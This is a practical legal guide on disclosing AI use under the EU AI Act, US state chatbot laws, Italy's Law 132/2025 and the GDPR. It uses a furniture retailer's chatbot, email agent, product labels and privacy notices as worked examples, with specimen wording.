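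| State | Penalty | Can users sue? |
|---|---|---|
| California | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Yes |
| Colorado | $5,000 per violation, with each output counted separately | No |
| Georgia | $10,000 per knowing violation, counted separately for each day and affected user | No |
| New York | Up to $15,000 a day, or up to $25,000 per violation of the rules on minors | No |
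| Washington | Up to $7,500 per violation in cases brought by the state | Yes |

How a state counts violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. Under a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, 1,000 outputs that broke the law could in theory lead to penalties of $5 million.

More rules are likely. In August 2026, Gluck and Fryc were tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. One of the federal proposals, the KIDS Act, had passed the House of Representatives and would require chatbots to disclose every three hours that they are not human.

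Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, a business that offers a product or service based on generative AI must tell users so in advance, whether or not anyone might be deceived. The maximum fine for failing to do this is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

A company that sells in several of these places can use the same notice in all of them. A clear statement at the start of every chat, with a label that stays visible, would probably satisfy Article 50(1) and the four state laws on ordinary sales. It should also bring the company within Utah's safe harbour.

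### Specimen notices for the retailer's chatbot

These notices are for the chatbot on the retailer's website and for a version that answers the telephone. They are written for a chatbot that doesn't decide refunds and that the retailer has instructed to suggest furniture care products.

| | Fails | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Website chat | "Hi, I'm Sophie, your personal shopping assistant! How can I help?" appears beside a photograph of a woman. The page footer reads "Services on this website use AI". | "**You are chatting with an AI system, not a person.** It can answer questions about delivery, returns and product sizes, and may suggest our care products. It can't decide refunds. To reach our staff, type 'staff' (weekdays, 9 to 5). Before returning anything, please check the deadline in our returns policy." |
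| Telephone | A short tone sounds, and then a natural-sounding voice says: "Hello, this is Tom from customer care. How can I help?" | "You are speaking to an AI system, not a person. It can tell you where your order is and explain how to return it. To speak to our staff, say 'staff' or press zero at any time." |

The "Sophie" chatbot doesn't make clear that it is AI because its name and photograph suggest a person, "assistant" is ambiguous, and the footer doesn't identify the chatbot as the service that uses AI. "Tom" is worse because callers have no screen to show them a label, and the tone doesn't help anyone who doesn't know what it means.

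Only the first sentence of each working notice is clearly compulsory under Article 50:

| Element | Status in the EU |
|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Required by law |
| What it can and can't do | Good practice |
| What it has been told to promote | Good practice |
| How to reach a person | Good practice in an ordinary shop |
| What the customer should check | Good practice |

**AI identity.** One of the Commission's examples is "You are interacting with an AI system". Adding "not a person" helps customers who are unsure what "AI" means. It also fits Maine's law, which requires a business to disclose that the consumer isn't dealing with a human. The notice calls the chatbot "it" because "I" would make it sound a little more like an employee, though neither the Act nor the guidelines forbid "I".

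Customers need to know a chatbot's limits more than they need to know how it works. If a retailer's notice says that its chatbot can't decide refunds, for example, customers won't waste time asking it for one. If the retailer later lets the chatbot reject claims, it must change the notice and check whether those rejections are significant decisions.

The notice mentions care products so that customers can judge the chatbot's suggestions with that in mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results on political persuasion suggest that an AI label alone may not help them do this, and the retailer loses little by adding a few words.

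**How to reach a person.** Article 50 doesn't give customers a right to speak to an employee, although other rules can, for instance when a company sells financial services at a distance. The contact route given in the notice has to work. If nobody answers at weekends, the notice should give the opening hours. An employee should occasionally test the route by typing "staff".

The website notice warns customers about the mistake most likely to cost them money, a wrong return deadline, and should link to the page where they can check it. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is true but doesn't tell customers what to do. On the telephone, the system could text customers the link whenever it quotes a deadline.

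The Air Canada case suggests that a warning probably won't protect the retailer from liability if the chatbot gets the deadline wrong. The warning is still worth including because it may prevent the mistake from doing harm.

The chatbot and the retailer's email agent also need wording for moments after the first notice:

| Situation | Specimen wording | Status in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks whether they are talking to a person | "No, this is an AI system. Type 'staff' to reach a person." | The first sentence is required; the second is good practice |
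| A customer starts to report damage | "A reminder: an AI system is collecting these details. Our staff will decide your claim." | The reminder is probably required; the second sentence is good practice |
| An employee leaves the chat and the software takes over again | "Our colleague has left the chat. You are back with the AI system." | Probably required, because the customer could think that the employee is still there |
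| The agent emails a courier | "This email is from an AI system acting for Example Furniture Ltd." | "AI system" is required; the company's name is required on the Commission's reading |

The line disclosing that an AI agent wrote an email belongs at the top. If it comes below the signature and the confidentiality notice, a dispatcher, for example, may change a delivery before reading it.

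## When does human review remove the duty to disclose?

Human review can remove a disclosure duty under Article 50 of the AI Act in two situations. A customer doesn't need to be told they are interacting with AI when an employee properly reviews an AI-drafted reply and sends it. AI-written text on matters of public interest doesn't need a label saying that AI made or altered it if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Realistic AI images need a label even after human review. In Italy, lawyers and other professionals must also tell clients about their use of AI, even if they check its output carefully.

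### Replies that an employee sends

When a service mixes AI answers with human ones, the European Commission requires an interaction notice for the AI answers unless they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the customer's main contacts. An employee's ability to step in isn't enough. If the furniture retailer's drafting tool sends each reply after five minutes unless an employee stops it, customers are dealing with the AI system, even if an employee is watching the queue.

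The Commission doesn't define "properly reviewed" for correspondence, and its guidelines can be read in two ways. One passage treats contact as indirect whenever a person, rather than the system, passes on the output, so clicking "send" might be enough. The passage on mixed services also requires proper review. The stricter reading better fits the purpose of the notice, which is to help people judge how far to trust an answer. A customer who sees an employee's name under a reply will assume that the employee has read it.

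The nearest official definition of human review covers published text and requires a deliberate examination of the substance, including the facts. It doesn't formally apply to letters, but a company that meets it would have a strong argument that its review was adequate. In a short reply, the substance may be a single fact. If a customer only asks when a sofa will arrive, an employee who takes 20 seconds to compare the date with the order has probably reviewed the reply properly. That check would not be enough if the reply also explained the customer's right to return the sofa.

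Human review is harder to defend as a reason not to disclose when staff approve drafts within seconds. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, a 160-word draft takes 40 seconds to read, so an employee who approves it after three seconds hasn't read it. A button that approves 20 drafts at once also lets staff approve drafts they haven't read. But a long pause doesn't prove careful review, since reviewers in the emissions experiment spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

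The amount of review worth paying for therefore affects what the retailer has to disclose. In the earlier worked example, it paid to check the 200 monthly replies about refunds or damage and send the other 1,800 unread. The law allows this, but those 1,800 replies need a notice. Checking them just to avoid the notice would cost €1,152 a month more than it saved, whereas the notice takes two sentences at the top of the email: "An AI system wrote and sent this reply. To reach our staff, answer with the word 'staff'."

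The tool's provider is responsible for this notice, so the retailer should ask the provider whether the tool adds it to unreviewed replies.

### Which published texts need a label?

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission explains each part of this phrase:

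- **Published** means that a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read the text, whether or not they pay for it. Private correspondence isn't published, even if it is professional, and neither is a text on a company's internal network.
- **Informing the public** means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. A slogan of three words may do none of these.
- **Matters of public interest** are relevant to society at large, locally or more widely, and merit public debate or scrutiny. They include politics, public services, justice, health, environmental protection, consumer safety and economic or scientific developments.

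The Commission's examples show how these criteria work together:

| Needs a label unless the exception applies | Needs no label under Article 50(4) |
|---|---|
| A listed company's report on its website, with information for investors | A consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law |
| A newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council decision | A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it |
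| A lifestyle article comparing how diets affect a disease | A fantasy novel |
| A weather institute's storm warning on social media | A product description without claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability |

The consultant's advice may concern an important public matter, but only the client receives it. If the client puts the advice on its website, the text is published and must be assessed again. If EU law had applied, Deloitte's report on Australia's welfare system would have needed the same assessment when the department published it.

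The qualification about product descriptions matters most to a shop. "Oak table, 180 cm long, seats six" needs no label, but adding "made from sustainably harvested oak" or "safe for a child's bedroom" might bring the description within Article 50(4). The Commission deliberately left such claims out of its example of exempt descriptions, so a retailer takes a risk if it relies on the argument that they are there to sell a table rather than to inform the public.

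The duty to disclose also depends on the date of publication. AI-written text that a company published before 2 August 2026 needs no label, but text it publishes on or after that date does, even if AI wrote it earlier. The retailer can leave its old catalogue pages as they are, but it can't do the same with drafts that are still unpublished on that date.

### What counts as review?

A company can use the exception for text only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

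The European Commission defines human review as one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examining the substance of a text, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually exercises authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of its facts and the reliability of its sources.

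The Commission accepts the exception for an AI-generated sustainability report if professionals in a relevant function, such as compliance, have reviewed it. Writing well doesn't necessarily qualify someone to do that review. The retailer's marketing assistant may improve every sentence of its report without being able to tell whether the emissions figures include the right warehouses. Reviewers in the emissions experiment missed most errors of that kind.

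The following don't count as review:

- correcting spelling and grammar
- having an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text
- having another AI system check the text
- approving the text without engaging with its substance

In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits articles, and a human editor then quickly checks their grammar. These articles still need a label. A company can use an AI checker, but a qualified person must also examine the text.

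Reviewing a sample has a similar limit. If the retailer reads 100 of 600 new descriptions that contain sustainability claims, it may get a good estimate of the error rate. But the exception covers only text that a person has reviewed, so the other 500 descriptions probably still need a label.

Article 50(4) mentions only "a process of human review or editorial control". The requirements for fact-checking and relevant knowledge come from the Commission's guidelines, and a court could accept less. But it would be hard to persuade a court that a spelling check alone removes the duty to disclose AI's role in a report on pollution.

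**Editorial responsibility.** The second condition is that an individual, an editorial board or the company itself has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The Commission expects the company to publish the identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or function where readers can easily find them. These details can go in a website's terms and conditions, although a disclosure label hidden there would not be acceptable.

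### AI edits after approval

A company loses the exception if AI makes substantive changes after the reviewer has approved the text, because the new version may contain errors that nobody has seen. For example, a compliance manager approves the sentence "most of our timber is certified", and an AI tool asked to make the report more concise changes it to "our timber is certified", which is false.

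Translations and summaries can cause the same problem. The European Commission accepts the exception for an AI-supported translation if a person has reviewed the translation itself. If the retailer approves its report in English and then has AI produce German and Polish versions, someone who can read those languages needs to review them before the retailer publishes them without a label. An AI-written summary for the website also needs its own review.

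The Commission's reference to "substantive" changes suggests that correcting a comma won't void the exception. The easiest way to avoid arguments is to lock the approved file, make only layout changes and compare the final wording with the approved version. If the meaning has changed, the reviewer should review the text again.

### Why review doesn't help with realistic images

Article 50(4) has a separate rule for deep fakes, which deployers must label even if a person has reviewed them. Deep fakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can be a deep fake. Content can be a deep fake even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone.

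If the retailer uses AI for its catalogue pictures, the guidelines suggest these answers:

| Picture | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| A photograph of a real sofa in an AI-generated living room | No, provided that the picture doesn't mislead people about the sofa |
| An AI-generated picture that makes the sofa's fabric look better than it is | Yes |
| A real sofa with a realistic AI-generated family sitting on it | Probably |
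| A dragon asleep on the sofa | No, because nobody would think that it was real |

A label doesn't make a misleading picture lawful. If the picture makes thin fabric look thick, the retailer may still be breaking consumer law and should replace the picture.

The rule on images also applies within a company. The Commission treats a realistic AI video of a chief executive congratulating the staff as a deep fake, but the same message in an AI-written email would not need a label because the text isn't published. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. An ordinary advertisement that shows how a product works is unlikely to qualify for this lighter rule.

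Treating text and images differently makes some sense, because a reviewer can establish that the statements in a report are true but can't make an invented family in an image real. Yet the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes labels as informing people about artificial origin, not about whether content is trustworthy. By that reasoning, reviewed text should keep its label too, because it still came from an AI system. The exception gives readers someone who is accountable for the text instead of information about its origin. This serves readers who mainly want accurate facts, but not those who object to AI-written text on principle.

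### What the code of practice asks for

Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which appeared in June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories that want to use the exception for text must have a policy for reviewing it before publication. The policy must be proportionate to the company's size and include at least:

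- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the procedures and staff that ensure adequate review

Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. The code doesn't require a record of each review, though companies may keep one.

A company can use the exception without signing the code. The European Commission expects a company that doesn't sign to explain how its own measures meet the legal requirements, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and warns that the authorities will probably ask it for more information. The authorities may treat measures taken under the code as a reason to reduce a fine, but signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. For a retailer that publishes one such report a year, following the code's procedure matters more than signing.

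A company's policy alone may not be enough if an authority asks about a particular text, because it doesn't show that anyone applied the policy to that text. For an important publication, a one-page record would provide this evidence with little effort.

### Duties that remain after review

Italy's Law 132/2025 is the clearest example of a disclosure duty that still applies after human review. Article 13, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), has applied since 10 October 2025. It allows members of the "intellectual professions" to use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must predominate. They must also give clients information about the AI systems they use, in "clear, simple and exhaustive" language. The article makes no exception for work that the professional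 has checked. The stated aim is to protect trust between professional and client, which explains why checking the work doesn't make disclosure unnecessary.

The professions include lawyers, engineers, architects and doctors, according to the Comitato Italiano Ingegneria dell'Informazione's *Impatto della Legge 132/2025* (2025). Selling sofas isn't one of them. But if the retailer hires an Italian architect to design a showroom, the architect must tell the retailer about any AI used for the work.

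The duty covers tasks that are low-risk elsewhere. The Ordine degli Psicologi del Piemonte's model notice for psychologists' clients, *Informativa sull'utilizzo di sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale (IA)* (2026), mentions summarising texts, searching documents and preparing drafts. Finanza e Fisco's *Uso dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* describes a model contract clause written by the accountants' national council. The clause limits AI to support tasks under effective human control. Clients can get details of the tools on request and can ask the accountant not to use AI, a right that Article 13 doesn't itself give them.

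Italian professionals disagree about how much they must disclose. The law journal La Nuova Procedura Civile (2025) argues in its model notice that lawyers needn't identify the type of AI, because the law doesn't expressly require it, lawyers don't tell clients which textbooks they consult, and "exhaustive" describes only the language. The last point is weak, because language that omits important information is hardly exhaustive, and Article 13 refers to information about the systems used. A notice that names the tasks and offers the tool's name on request is safer than "we may use AI".

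A professional might also cite Article 3(5) of the same law, under which the law adds no obligations to those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. Article 3(5) is more convincingly read as covering the rules for the technology, while Article 13 governs a professional's relationship with a client. A broader reading would leave little of the duty to inform clients. Fondazione Inarcassa (2025), a foundation for architects and engineers, points out that Article 13 sets no specific penalty. A client could still complain of a breach, however. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026) reports that a decree adapting Italian law to the AI Act took effect on 23 October 2026, so professionals should also check for later changes.

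Human review of a text doesn't remove the provider's separate duty to mark AI output in a way that software can detect. A letter that an employee has checked may therefore still carry an invisible watermark, and a recipient with the right tool could discover that AI drafted it. According to the European Commission's code, texts under 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, are often too short for a reliable watermark, so a short delivery update may carry no detectable mark. A company that lawfully omits a label should still be ready to answer honestly if someone asks.

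### Specimen labels for the retailer

The retailer can review product descriptions that make claims about safety or sustainability, label them, or write the claims without AI. If 600 of its 5,000 new descriptions contain such a claim and a proper check takes five minutes, reviewing them would take 50 hours and cost €1,500 at €30 an hour. Writing the claims without AI may be cheaper. A qualified employee would write and check one sentence about each type of certified timber, and the software would insert it word for word. The AI would then write only about matters such as size and colour. Unlike a label, this arrangement should also prevent false claims, though the guidelines don't discuss it.

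The sustainability report concerns environmental protection, so it needs either a label or a proper review, even though the retailer isn't a listed company. The retailer already has good reason to check every figure and source, so it can use the exception with little extra work.

| Content | Specimen wording | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Description with a timber claim that nobody has reviewed | "**AI GENERATED.** An AI system wrote this text. No employee has checked it." | Directly above the description |
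| Photograph of a real sofa with an AI-generated family added | "**AI MODIFIED.** The people in this picture are not real." | On the picture, in the top right corner |
| Sustainability report that meets both conditions | No label. "Editorial responsibility: Head of Compliance, Example Furniture Ltd, report@furniture.example" | On the page with the publisher's details |

Under the code, a label's main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", and people must be able to notice it without clicking. The words "generated" and "modified" are optional, but the European Commission found in user tests that such words made the labels clearer. It offers free icons with both versions. The second sentence in each specimen label is also optional. It gives readers a reason to treat the timber claim with care and identifies which part of the picture is artificial.

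A retailer that is embarrassed to publish "no employee has checked it" should treat that embarrassment as a reason to check the text. Leaving out the sentence would make the page look better but would not make the timber claim more reliable.

### A specimen review record

This record is for the retailer's sustainability report. All the details are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Sustainability report, English version 7 |
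| AI's role | Drafted chapters 2 to 5 from company data |
| Reviewer | Maria Keller, compliance manager, trained in emissions accounting |
| Facts checked | Compared all 46 figures with invoices and meter readings; opened all 12 cited sources |
| Omissions checked | Compared the report with the list of company sites; one warehouse was missing |
| Changes | Added the warehouse, corrected three figures and deleted "all our timber is certified" |
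| Decision | Approved on 12 October 2026 |
| Changes after approval | Layout only; a file comparison found no new wording |
| Editorial responsibility | Example Furniture Ltd, through its Head of Compliance |

The entries on facts, omissions and changes are better evidence than a signature because someone else can repeat the checks. A review can be genuine even if it leads to no changes, but the record should then be especially clear about what the reviewer checked and against what. The German and Polish versions need their own records.

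A form like this would be excessive for draft replies, because even one minute of paperwork for each of 2,000 replies would take 33 hours a month. The software can instead save the AI's draft, the reply sent, the employee's name, and when the employee opened the draft and sent the reply. For replies about money, it can also record whether the employee opened the order. The retailer can use these logs to find approvals that were too fast to be genuine, but should keep them only as long as it needs them. It shouldn't use them to rank its staff, because that could turn a low-risk drafting tool into a high-risk system.

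## How should a privacy notice describe the use of AI?

Customers who chat with the furniture retailer's AI system should get two kinds of information. The interaction notice tells them that they are dealing with a machine. The privacy notice explains what the retailer does with their personal data, such as how long it stores the chat and which other companies receive it. The GDPR requires a privacy notice whether or not a company uses AI, so the notice also has to cover tools that customers never see, including the meeting assistant and the software that drafts replies.

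### What Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR require

Article 13 applies when a company gets data from the person concerned, for instance when a customer types an order number into the chat. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, as when a customer's email mentions a neighbour. The items below come from the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and the EU's list is almost the same:

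| What the notice must cover | Where AI comes in at the retailer |
|---|---|
| The controller and its contact details | This is the retailer, as long as the AI vendor works only on its behalf |
| Purposes and legal basis | The purpose is the task, such as summarising meetings |
| The legitimate interest, if that is the legal basis | For example, answering customers faster |
| Recipients, or categories of recipients | The AI vendor |
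| Transfers abroad and the safeguards for them | The vendor may process the data in the US |
| Storage period, or how the company sets it | Recordings, transcripts, summaries and the vendor's logs may each have a different one |
| Rights, including the right to complain to the authority | People can have a wrong summary corrected |
| Whether people must provide the data, and what happens if they don't | Customers can telephone instead of using the chatbot |
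| Solely automated significant decisions | Extra information, explained below |
| Under Article 14 only: the categories of data and their source | The customer or colleague who mentioned the person |

Article 12 adds that the information must be concise, easy to find and in plain language.

According to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Information to Be Provided Where Data Are Collected from the Data Subject*, each purpose in a privacy notice needs to be specific and matched to its legal basis. Listing six purposes in one paragraph and four legal bases in the next isn't enough. A company that doesn't state its legitimate interest in the notice can't rely on that interest.

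AI also creates new personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has held that Article 14 covers data that a controller generates itself. When the meeting assistant writes that Ben promised to call the supplier, the retailer has probably generated data about Ben. Its notice should therefore mention summaries and task lists as well as recordings.

### Must the notice mention AI at all?

Neither list explicitly requires a privacy notice to state that the business uses AI. It is debatable whether the general duties of fairness and transparency require it anyway.

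One argument against a general duty to mention AI in privacy notices is that the GDPR's legislators required information about technology for automated decisions and could have done so elsewhere. For everything else, they required information about purposes, recipients and storage, which matter to people whatever software a company uses, and nobody expects a notice to mention a spreadsheet. The AI Act also has its own disclosure rules, which deliberately leave out many uses, and reading a broader duty into the GDPR would undo that choice. Longer notices are also less likely to be read.

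The argument in favour starts with the GDPR's preamble, under which people should know that a company processes their data and "to what extent". The 2017 draft of *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679*, by the Article 29 Working Party (the former group of EU data protection authorities), builds on this by recommending that a company separately spell out the most important consequences of complex, technical or unexpected processing. Few suppliers who join a video call would expect software to attribute promises to them and send the result to an American company.

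The first argument is convincing for a spelling checker, and the second for a tool that records people's voices or writes new statements about them. The dispute often matters little in practice, because a notice that accurately describes the purpose and recipients already makes the use of AI clear. A retailer that writes "a software company transcribes and summarises our meetings" gains nothing by leaving out "using AI". It is safer to mention AI wherever it changes what happens to people's data in a way they wouldn't expect.

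### Extra information about automated decisions

A company that makes significant decisions about people solely by automated means must say so in its privacy notice. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences for the person. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

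A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It refused to say more, citing trade secrets. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested her credit was very good.

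An expert appointed by that court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. In its judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, the Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible.

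The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the retailer used software to approve sofa purchases on instalments, it might write: "We refused because you have missed two payments since March. With no missed payments, we would have approved this amount." This is more useful to the customer than an equation because she can check whether she missed those payments.

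A company can't refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret.

The judgment concerned one person's request, but the Court treats the right of access and the duties in Articles 13 and 14 as parts of a whole. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) separates the right from the duties in draft guidance published on 21 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) describes a general explanation, usually in the privacy notice, that covers the logic, the kinds of data and the weight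 of each factor. People could then ask for an explanation of their own case.

A routine meeting summary involves no decision about anyone, so the retailer doesn't have to explain the software's logic to participants, including how a language model predicts words. That changes if the retailer lets software set bonuses based on the summaries.

The EDPS goes further than the Court and advises the EU's institutions to explain the logic of automated steps that prepare a decision, even if a person makes it. The GDPR allows this, because it requires the information "at least" for solely automated decisions. The retailer would do well to follow this advice when it ranks job applicants. A list of who will call which supplier doesn't normally prepare a decision about a person, so even this broader approach wouldn't cover it.

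### What the authorities recommend on wording

The Article 29 Working Party's draft gives the most specific advice. It rejects "We may use your personal data to develop new services" because readers can't tell what the services are or how their data will help. It also advises against words such as "may", "might" and "often", and against describing only harmless, predictable examples. The group adopted the final version in April 2018, long before most offices had generative AI, but vague notices about AI also leave readers unable to tell how their data will be used.

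The ICO's general guidance on the right to be informed advises organisations that apply AI to personal data to be upfront about it and explain why they use it. This is the clearest official support for mentioning AI by name, but as guidance it does not add to the information that the law requires in a privacy notice.

In the EDPS's example, the privacy notice for an EU institution's website chatbot covers the usual items, such as the purpose, recipients and storage period. It also explains how the system works and whether the institution may use people's messages to refine it. The EDPS expects institutions to get the necessary information from their suppliers and to keep the notice up to date. A company needs to know where its vendor stores chats before it can write the notice.

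On 13 July 2026, the AP published a checklist for organisations that want to use generative AI. According to GRC Report's *Dutch Privacy Regulator Draws GDPR Guardrails for Generative AI*, the AP wants them to ask first whether they can achieve their aim without personal data. Nemko Digital's *Dutch DPA Issues GDPR Compliance* (2026) reports that the AP considers "improving efficiency" too vague a purpose, and that organisations must be able to explain how the system works and what data it uses. The checklist is mainly about choosing and running a system, but a company that has answered these questions has most of the facts its notice needs.

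Spain's AEPD doesn't give advice on notices in its internal AI policy. However, its list of points to check before buying an AI tool covers several things that a notice should get right:

- whether the vendor uses conversations or files to improve its models, and whether the customer can prevent this
- whether the vendor's staff read conversations, and under what safeguards
- where the vendor stores and processes the data, and for how long
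- what usage data the vendor collects, such as logs and device identifiers

Two EU projects may change what a privacy notice should say about AI. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities cooperate, is preparing guidelines with the Commission on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but these don't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) also announced on 19 March that 25 authorities would take part in a joint enforcement action for 2026 on Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR. No results seem to be out yet, but the law firm CMS explains that the authorities analyse each year's action in the following year.

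The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were not final in late August, according to Nemko Digital. As first proposed, they would relax Article 13 for some simple customer relationships, but not where a company passes the data to other recipients. A retailer that sends customers' messages to an AI vendor would probably benefit little.

### Do the data train the vendor's model?

Many customers will care more about whether their data are used to train a model than about which tool writes the emails. Once a developer has trained a model on personal data, finding or removing a particular person's information can be hard. Nemko Digital reports that the AP recognises this difficulty and currently suggests filtering the model's output. A promise that customers can "delete their data at any time" may therefore be false if the data have already been used for training.

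"We don't use your data to train AI" can also be untrue in ways the retailer doesn't notice. The vendor may train on messages employees rate with a thumbs-up, or the protection may apply only to a more expensive subscription. Training may be turned off for the chatbot but on for the meeting assistant. For external systems that handle personal data, the AEPD wants evidence beyond contractual promises. A small retailer can't inspect a vendor's servers, but it can check the contract, save a dated copy of the settings and check them again after each major update.

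If the vendor uses the data for its own models, the retailer must say so in the notice. The retailer also needs a legal basis for handing over the data, and even a clear notice doesn't provide one.

The retailer may also want to train a system itself. ECP's *Break out sessie Generative AI GDPR* (2025), a Dutch workshop report, describes a company considering training a model on its customer service chats so that the model can answer questions on its own. The chats contain personal data that the company collected for another purpose, and it hasn't told its customers about the plan. Article 13(3) would require it to tell them before the training starts. It would also have to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, or find another lawful route such as consent. Removing names, addresses and order numbers first would reduce the problem, though what people wrote can sometimes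 still identify them.

### Specimen clauses for the retailer

These clauses belong in a full privacy notice that also contains the retailer's contact details, a complete list of rights and how to complain to the authority. The vendors, storage periods and safeguards are invented, so a company that copies the wording has to replace them with its own. The middle column of each table forms the complete clause.

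**Meeting summaries**

| Poor version | Better version | What the change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| "We may use AI to improve our services." | "When we record a meeting, an AI tool transcribes it and writes a summary with a list of tasks, so that everyone has a record of what was agreed." | It says when the tool runs, what it produces and why. "May" left all of this open. |
| "We process data where the law allows." | "Our legal basis is our legitimate interest in having an accurate record of business meetings." | It names the legal basis and the interest, as Article 13 requires. |
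| "We share data with trusted partners." | "Example Notes Inc. does this for us in the United States, under the EU's standard contractual clauses. Write to us for a copy. It does not use the recordings to train AI models." | It identifies the recipient, the country and the safeguard, and answers the question about training. |
| "We keep data for as long as necessary." | "We delete the recording and the transcript after 30 days and the summary after one year." | People can check a date, but not "necessary". |
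| "You have rights under the GDPR." | "The summary can attribute a statement to the wrong person. If that happens to you, tell us and we will correct it." | It describes the likeliest error and how to put it right. |
| No equivalent | "**You can object to our use of the tool**, before or after the meeting." | A company that relies on legitimate interests must present the right to object clearly and separately. |

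For people in the UK, the retailer also needs a safeguard that UK law recognises. Some countries require the participants' consent to record a conversation, and this clause doesn't replace that consent.

**Draft replies**

| Poor version | Better version | What the change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| "We may use AI to offer you a personalised service." | "When you email us, an AI tool reads your message and your order details and drafts a reply." | It identifies the data and the task. The Working Party rejected almost the same phrase about "personalised services". |
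| "A person always reviews the output." | "An employee checks every reply about refunds or damage before we send it. The AI system sends other replies itself, and each of those says so." | It matches what the retailer does. |
| "We process your data to perform our contract with you." | "Our legal basis for using the tool is our legitimate interest in answering customers quickly. **You can object to this.**" | The retailer could answer without AI, so the contract is a weak basis for using it. |
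| "We work with industry-leading providers." | "Example Mail GmbH in Germany runs the tool for us and deletes your message after 30 days. We keep our correspondence with you for three years." | It replaces praise with a name, a place and two storage periods. |
| "Your data are safe with us." | "Example Mail GmbH does not use your messages to train AI models." | It makes a specific promise that somebody can check. |

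*Dutch Privacy Regulator Issues New GDPR Playbook for Generative AI* (2026), by the compliance software vendor Captain Compliance, argues that processing doesn't become necessary for a contract merely because AI makes the service faster. The change of legal basis is based on this argument, but the retailer can still rely on the contract for reading the customer's message and finding the order.

**Chatbot logs**

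| Poor version | Better version | What the change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| "Chats may be recorded for training and quality purposes." | "We store your chat for 30 days to fix faults and deal with complaints. Each month our staff also read a random sample to count the chatbot's mistakes." | "Training" could mean teaching employees or training an AI model. Customers also learn that people may read their chats. |
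| "By using this chat, you accept our privacy policy." | "Our legal basis is our legitimate interest in a chatbot that gives correct answers. **You can object to this.**" | Opening a chat window is not valid consent to everything in a policy. |
| "We may share chats with affiliates and partners." | "Example Chat GmbH in Germany runs the chatbot for us. Neither we nor Example Chat GmbH use your chat to train AI models." | It covers both companies that could train a model. |
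| "You can delete your data at any time." | "You can ask us for a copy of your chat or ask us to delete it. After 30 days we no longer have it, unless you have made a complaint that we are still handling." | It explains why a later request may find nothing. |

In the EDPS's example, the institution relies on consent for its chatbot, and users can withdraw it at any time. If the retailer did the same, it would have to offer a real choice before the chat and stop using the data when someone withdrew consent. The EDPS also describes a person who asks for a copy of old chats, and the institution answers that it keeps nothing beyond 30 days and didn't use the chats for training. The retailer can give such an answer only if its vendor also deletes the chats on time.

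### "A person always reviews the output"

This sentence is popular because it sounds reassuring and seems to have no drawbacks, but a single exception makes "always" false. If the retailer's employees read 99.5% of 2,000 monthly replies, ten customers a month get an untrue assurance. If staff lack the time to check everything, as in an earlier example, up to 800 replies a month could go out unread.

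A false assurance does more harm than silence, because customers who trust it may check less themselves. It can also breach consumer law and conflicts with the GDPR's requirement that processing be fair and transparent. If the retailer later has to defend a refusal as a human decision, its logs of three-second approvals may contradict its notice.

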